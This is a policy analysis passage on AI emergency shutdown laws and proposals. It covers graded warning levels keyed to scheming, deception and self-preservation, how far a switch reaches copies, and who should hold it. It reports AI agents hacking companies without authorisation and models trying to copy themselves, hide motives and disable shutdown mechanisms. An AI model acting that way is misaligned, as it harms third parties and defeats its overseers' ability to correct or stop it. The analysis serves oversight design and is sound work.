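| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | An uncontrollable AI system | No deadline in Kennedy's account | No test in Kennedy's account | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September 2026 |
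| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation whose network the agent uses | The organisation's judgement | Access revocable "at any time" | No test in the sponsors' summary | Announced on 9 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People who oversee the system | Their judgement | No fixed deadline | General testing before sale, but no set shutdown drill | Law, with the start postponed |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | European Commission | Its judgement of the risk | No fixed deadline | No set shutdown drill | In force |
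| SB 1047 | Developer | Conditions it set beforehand | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit, but no set drill | Vetoed in 2024 |

Serious incidents are too rare for their growth rate to be a statistically reliable basis for a law. If incidents occur independently, a rise from 4 one month to 8 the next is only about 1.2 standard errors above no change. A doubling reaches three standard errors only when there are about 27 incidents in the first month and 54 in the second.

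Counts of active agents or requests are large enough to avoid this problem. A law could require companies to monitor such metrics and choose growth thresholds that a regulator can inspect, without setting the same threshold for every system.

### Graded warning levels

A graded trigger starts with small measures and leads to a full shutdown only when the evidence is strong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels above a normal level of zero. The levels are based on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

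The institute has not yet published specific responses. As an illustration, the last column of the table pairs the institute's levels with measures similar to those in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Level | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Investigate and monitor more closely |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings on the same indicator | Suspend the accounts involved |
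| 3 | Several incidents in use, with a consistent pattern | Slow the service or disable the capability involved |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Suspend the model and switch to a backup |
| 5 | Failure of control mechanisms and corrective measures, with harm at scale | Shut down everything still within reach |

Grading the response makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where a full stop cost $50,000 and the harm $5 million, stopping was worthwhile if the probability of harm was at least about 1%. If suspending one account costs $500 and would prevent the same harm, it is worthwhile at 0.01%.

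A full shutdown must come before Level 5, because corrective measures no longer work at that level. The levels also don't account for speed. Ten incidents in a year and ten in a day could both count as "multiple", although ten in a day leaves far less time to respond. A regulator could add a rule that moves a case up one level if the number of agents involved is growing faster than a set rate.

The Hugging Face incident is also hard to classify under these levels. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it caused real harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. The levels would be more useful if they depended on an incident's effects rather than where it started.

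### The case for a legal requirement

The incidents of 2026 are the supporters' best evidence. In August, Ted Lieu argued that Congress had to pass his bill that year because advanced AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The agents in those cases depended on models that the models' developers controlled, so stopping the model service would have stopped the agents. A company that has never built or practised such a stop would lose time in an emergency.

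Supporters can also point to emergency stops in other industries. The EU's Machinery Directive requires most machines to have one that stops the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The same principle could apply to AI, since a search engine is unlikely to need the same switch as an agent with access to thousands of servers. Applying it would also answer much of Paul's objection.

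Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a legal requirement could also help customers by letting them rely on controls they can verify instead of on a vendor's claims. That benefit depends on tests, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

### Copies, dependent services and attacks on the switch

Critics doubt that a switch could reach every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Semafor adds that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy that the developer's switch can't stop.

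A switch that misses some copies can still give people time to respond. Suppose it stops 99% of an AI's copies and the remaining 1% grow by 10% an hour. They would take about 48 hours to return to the original number. If they can't obtain more computers, they stay at 1%. The objection that a switch will miss some copies is therefore very strong for models with public weights, and much weaker for models that run only on their developer's servers.

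A shutdown could also disrupt services that depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a switch triggered too readily, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm. Guccione thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and lists moving users to a backup or an earlier version as a possible measure. But an earlier version may have the same fault, so essential services need an alternative that works differently. They also need one for ordinary outages.

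An attacker who took control of the shutdown switch could cut off every customer at once. They could also provoke a shutdown by imitating runaway growth, for example by opening thousands of accounts that send rapidly growing numbers of requests. Suspending only those accounts first would limit the damage. Companies could also require two people to approve a full shutdown, but if the second person takes half an hour to respond, a metric that doubles every hour will grow by another 41% in that time.

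### Who should hold the switch

Developers, customers and governments each have a claim to the power to shut an AI system down. A customer can revoke an agent's access to the customer's own systems without affecting anyone else. A developer can stop the model for all its customers and usually knows most about how it works. Both can act without waiting for officials to consult each other. OpenAI's new rule gives its staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days just to report an incident.

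The best argument for letting governments shut down AI systems is that a developer may hesitate to stop a profitable system while its rivals keep theirs running. The best argument against it is that officials could misuse the power, for example to punish a company that has criticised them. Court review reduces this risk, but a company may lose its customers before the court rules. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no expiry date for orders.

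These are reasons to let the developer and the government each stop a system independently, much as any one channel can shut down the research reactor at MIT. The developer, or its automatic monitor, would normally act first, and the government would act if the developer refused. Restarting should be harder than stopping, so a developer that has stopped its own system should have to find the cause before restarting it. A government shutdown order should lapse after a few days unless officials can justify renewing it.
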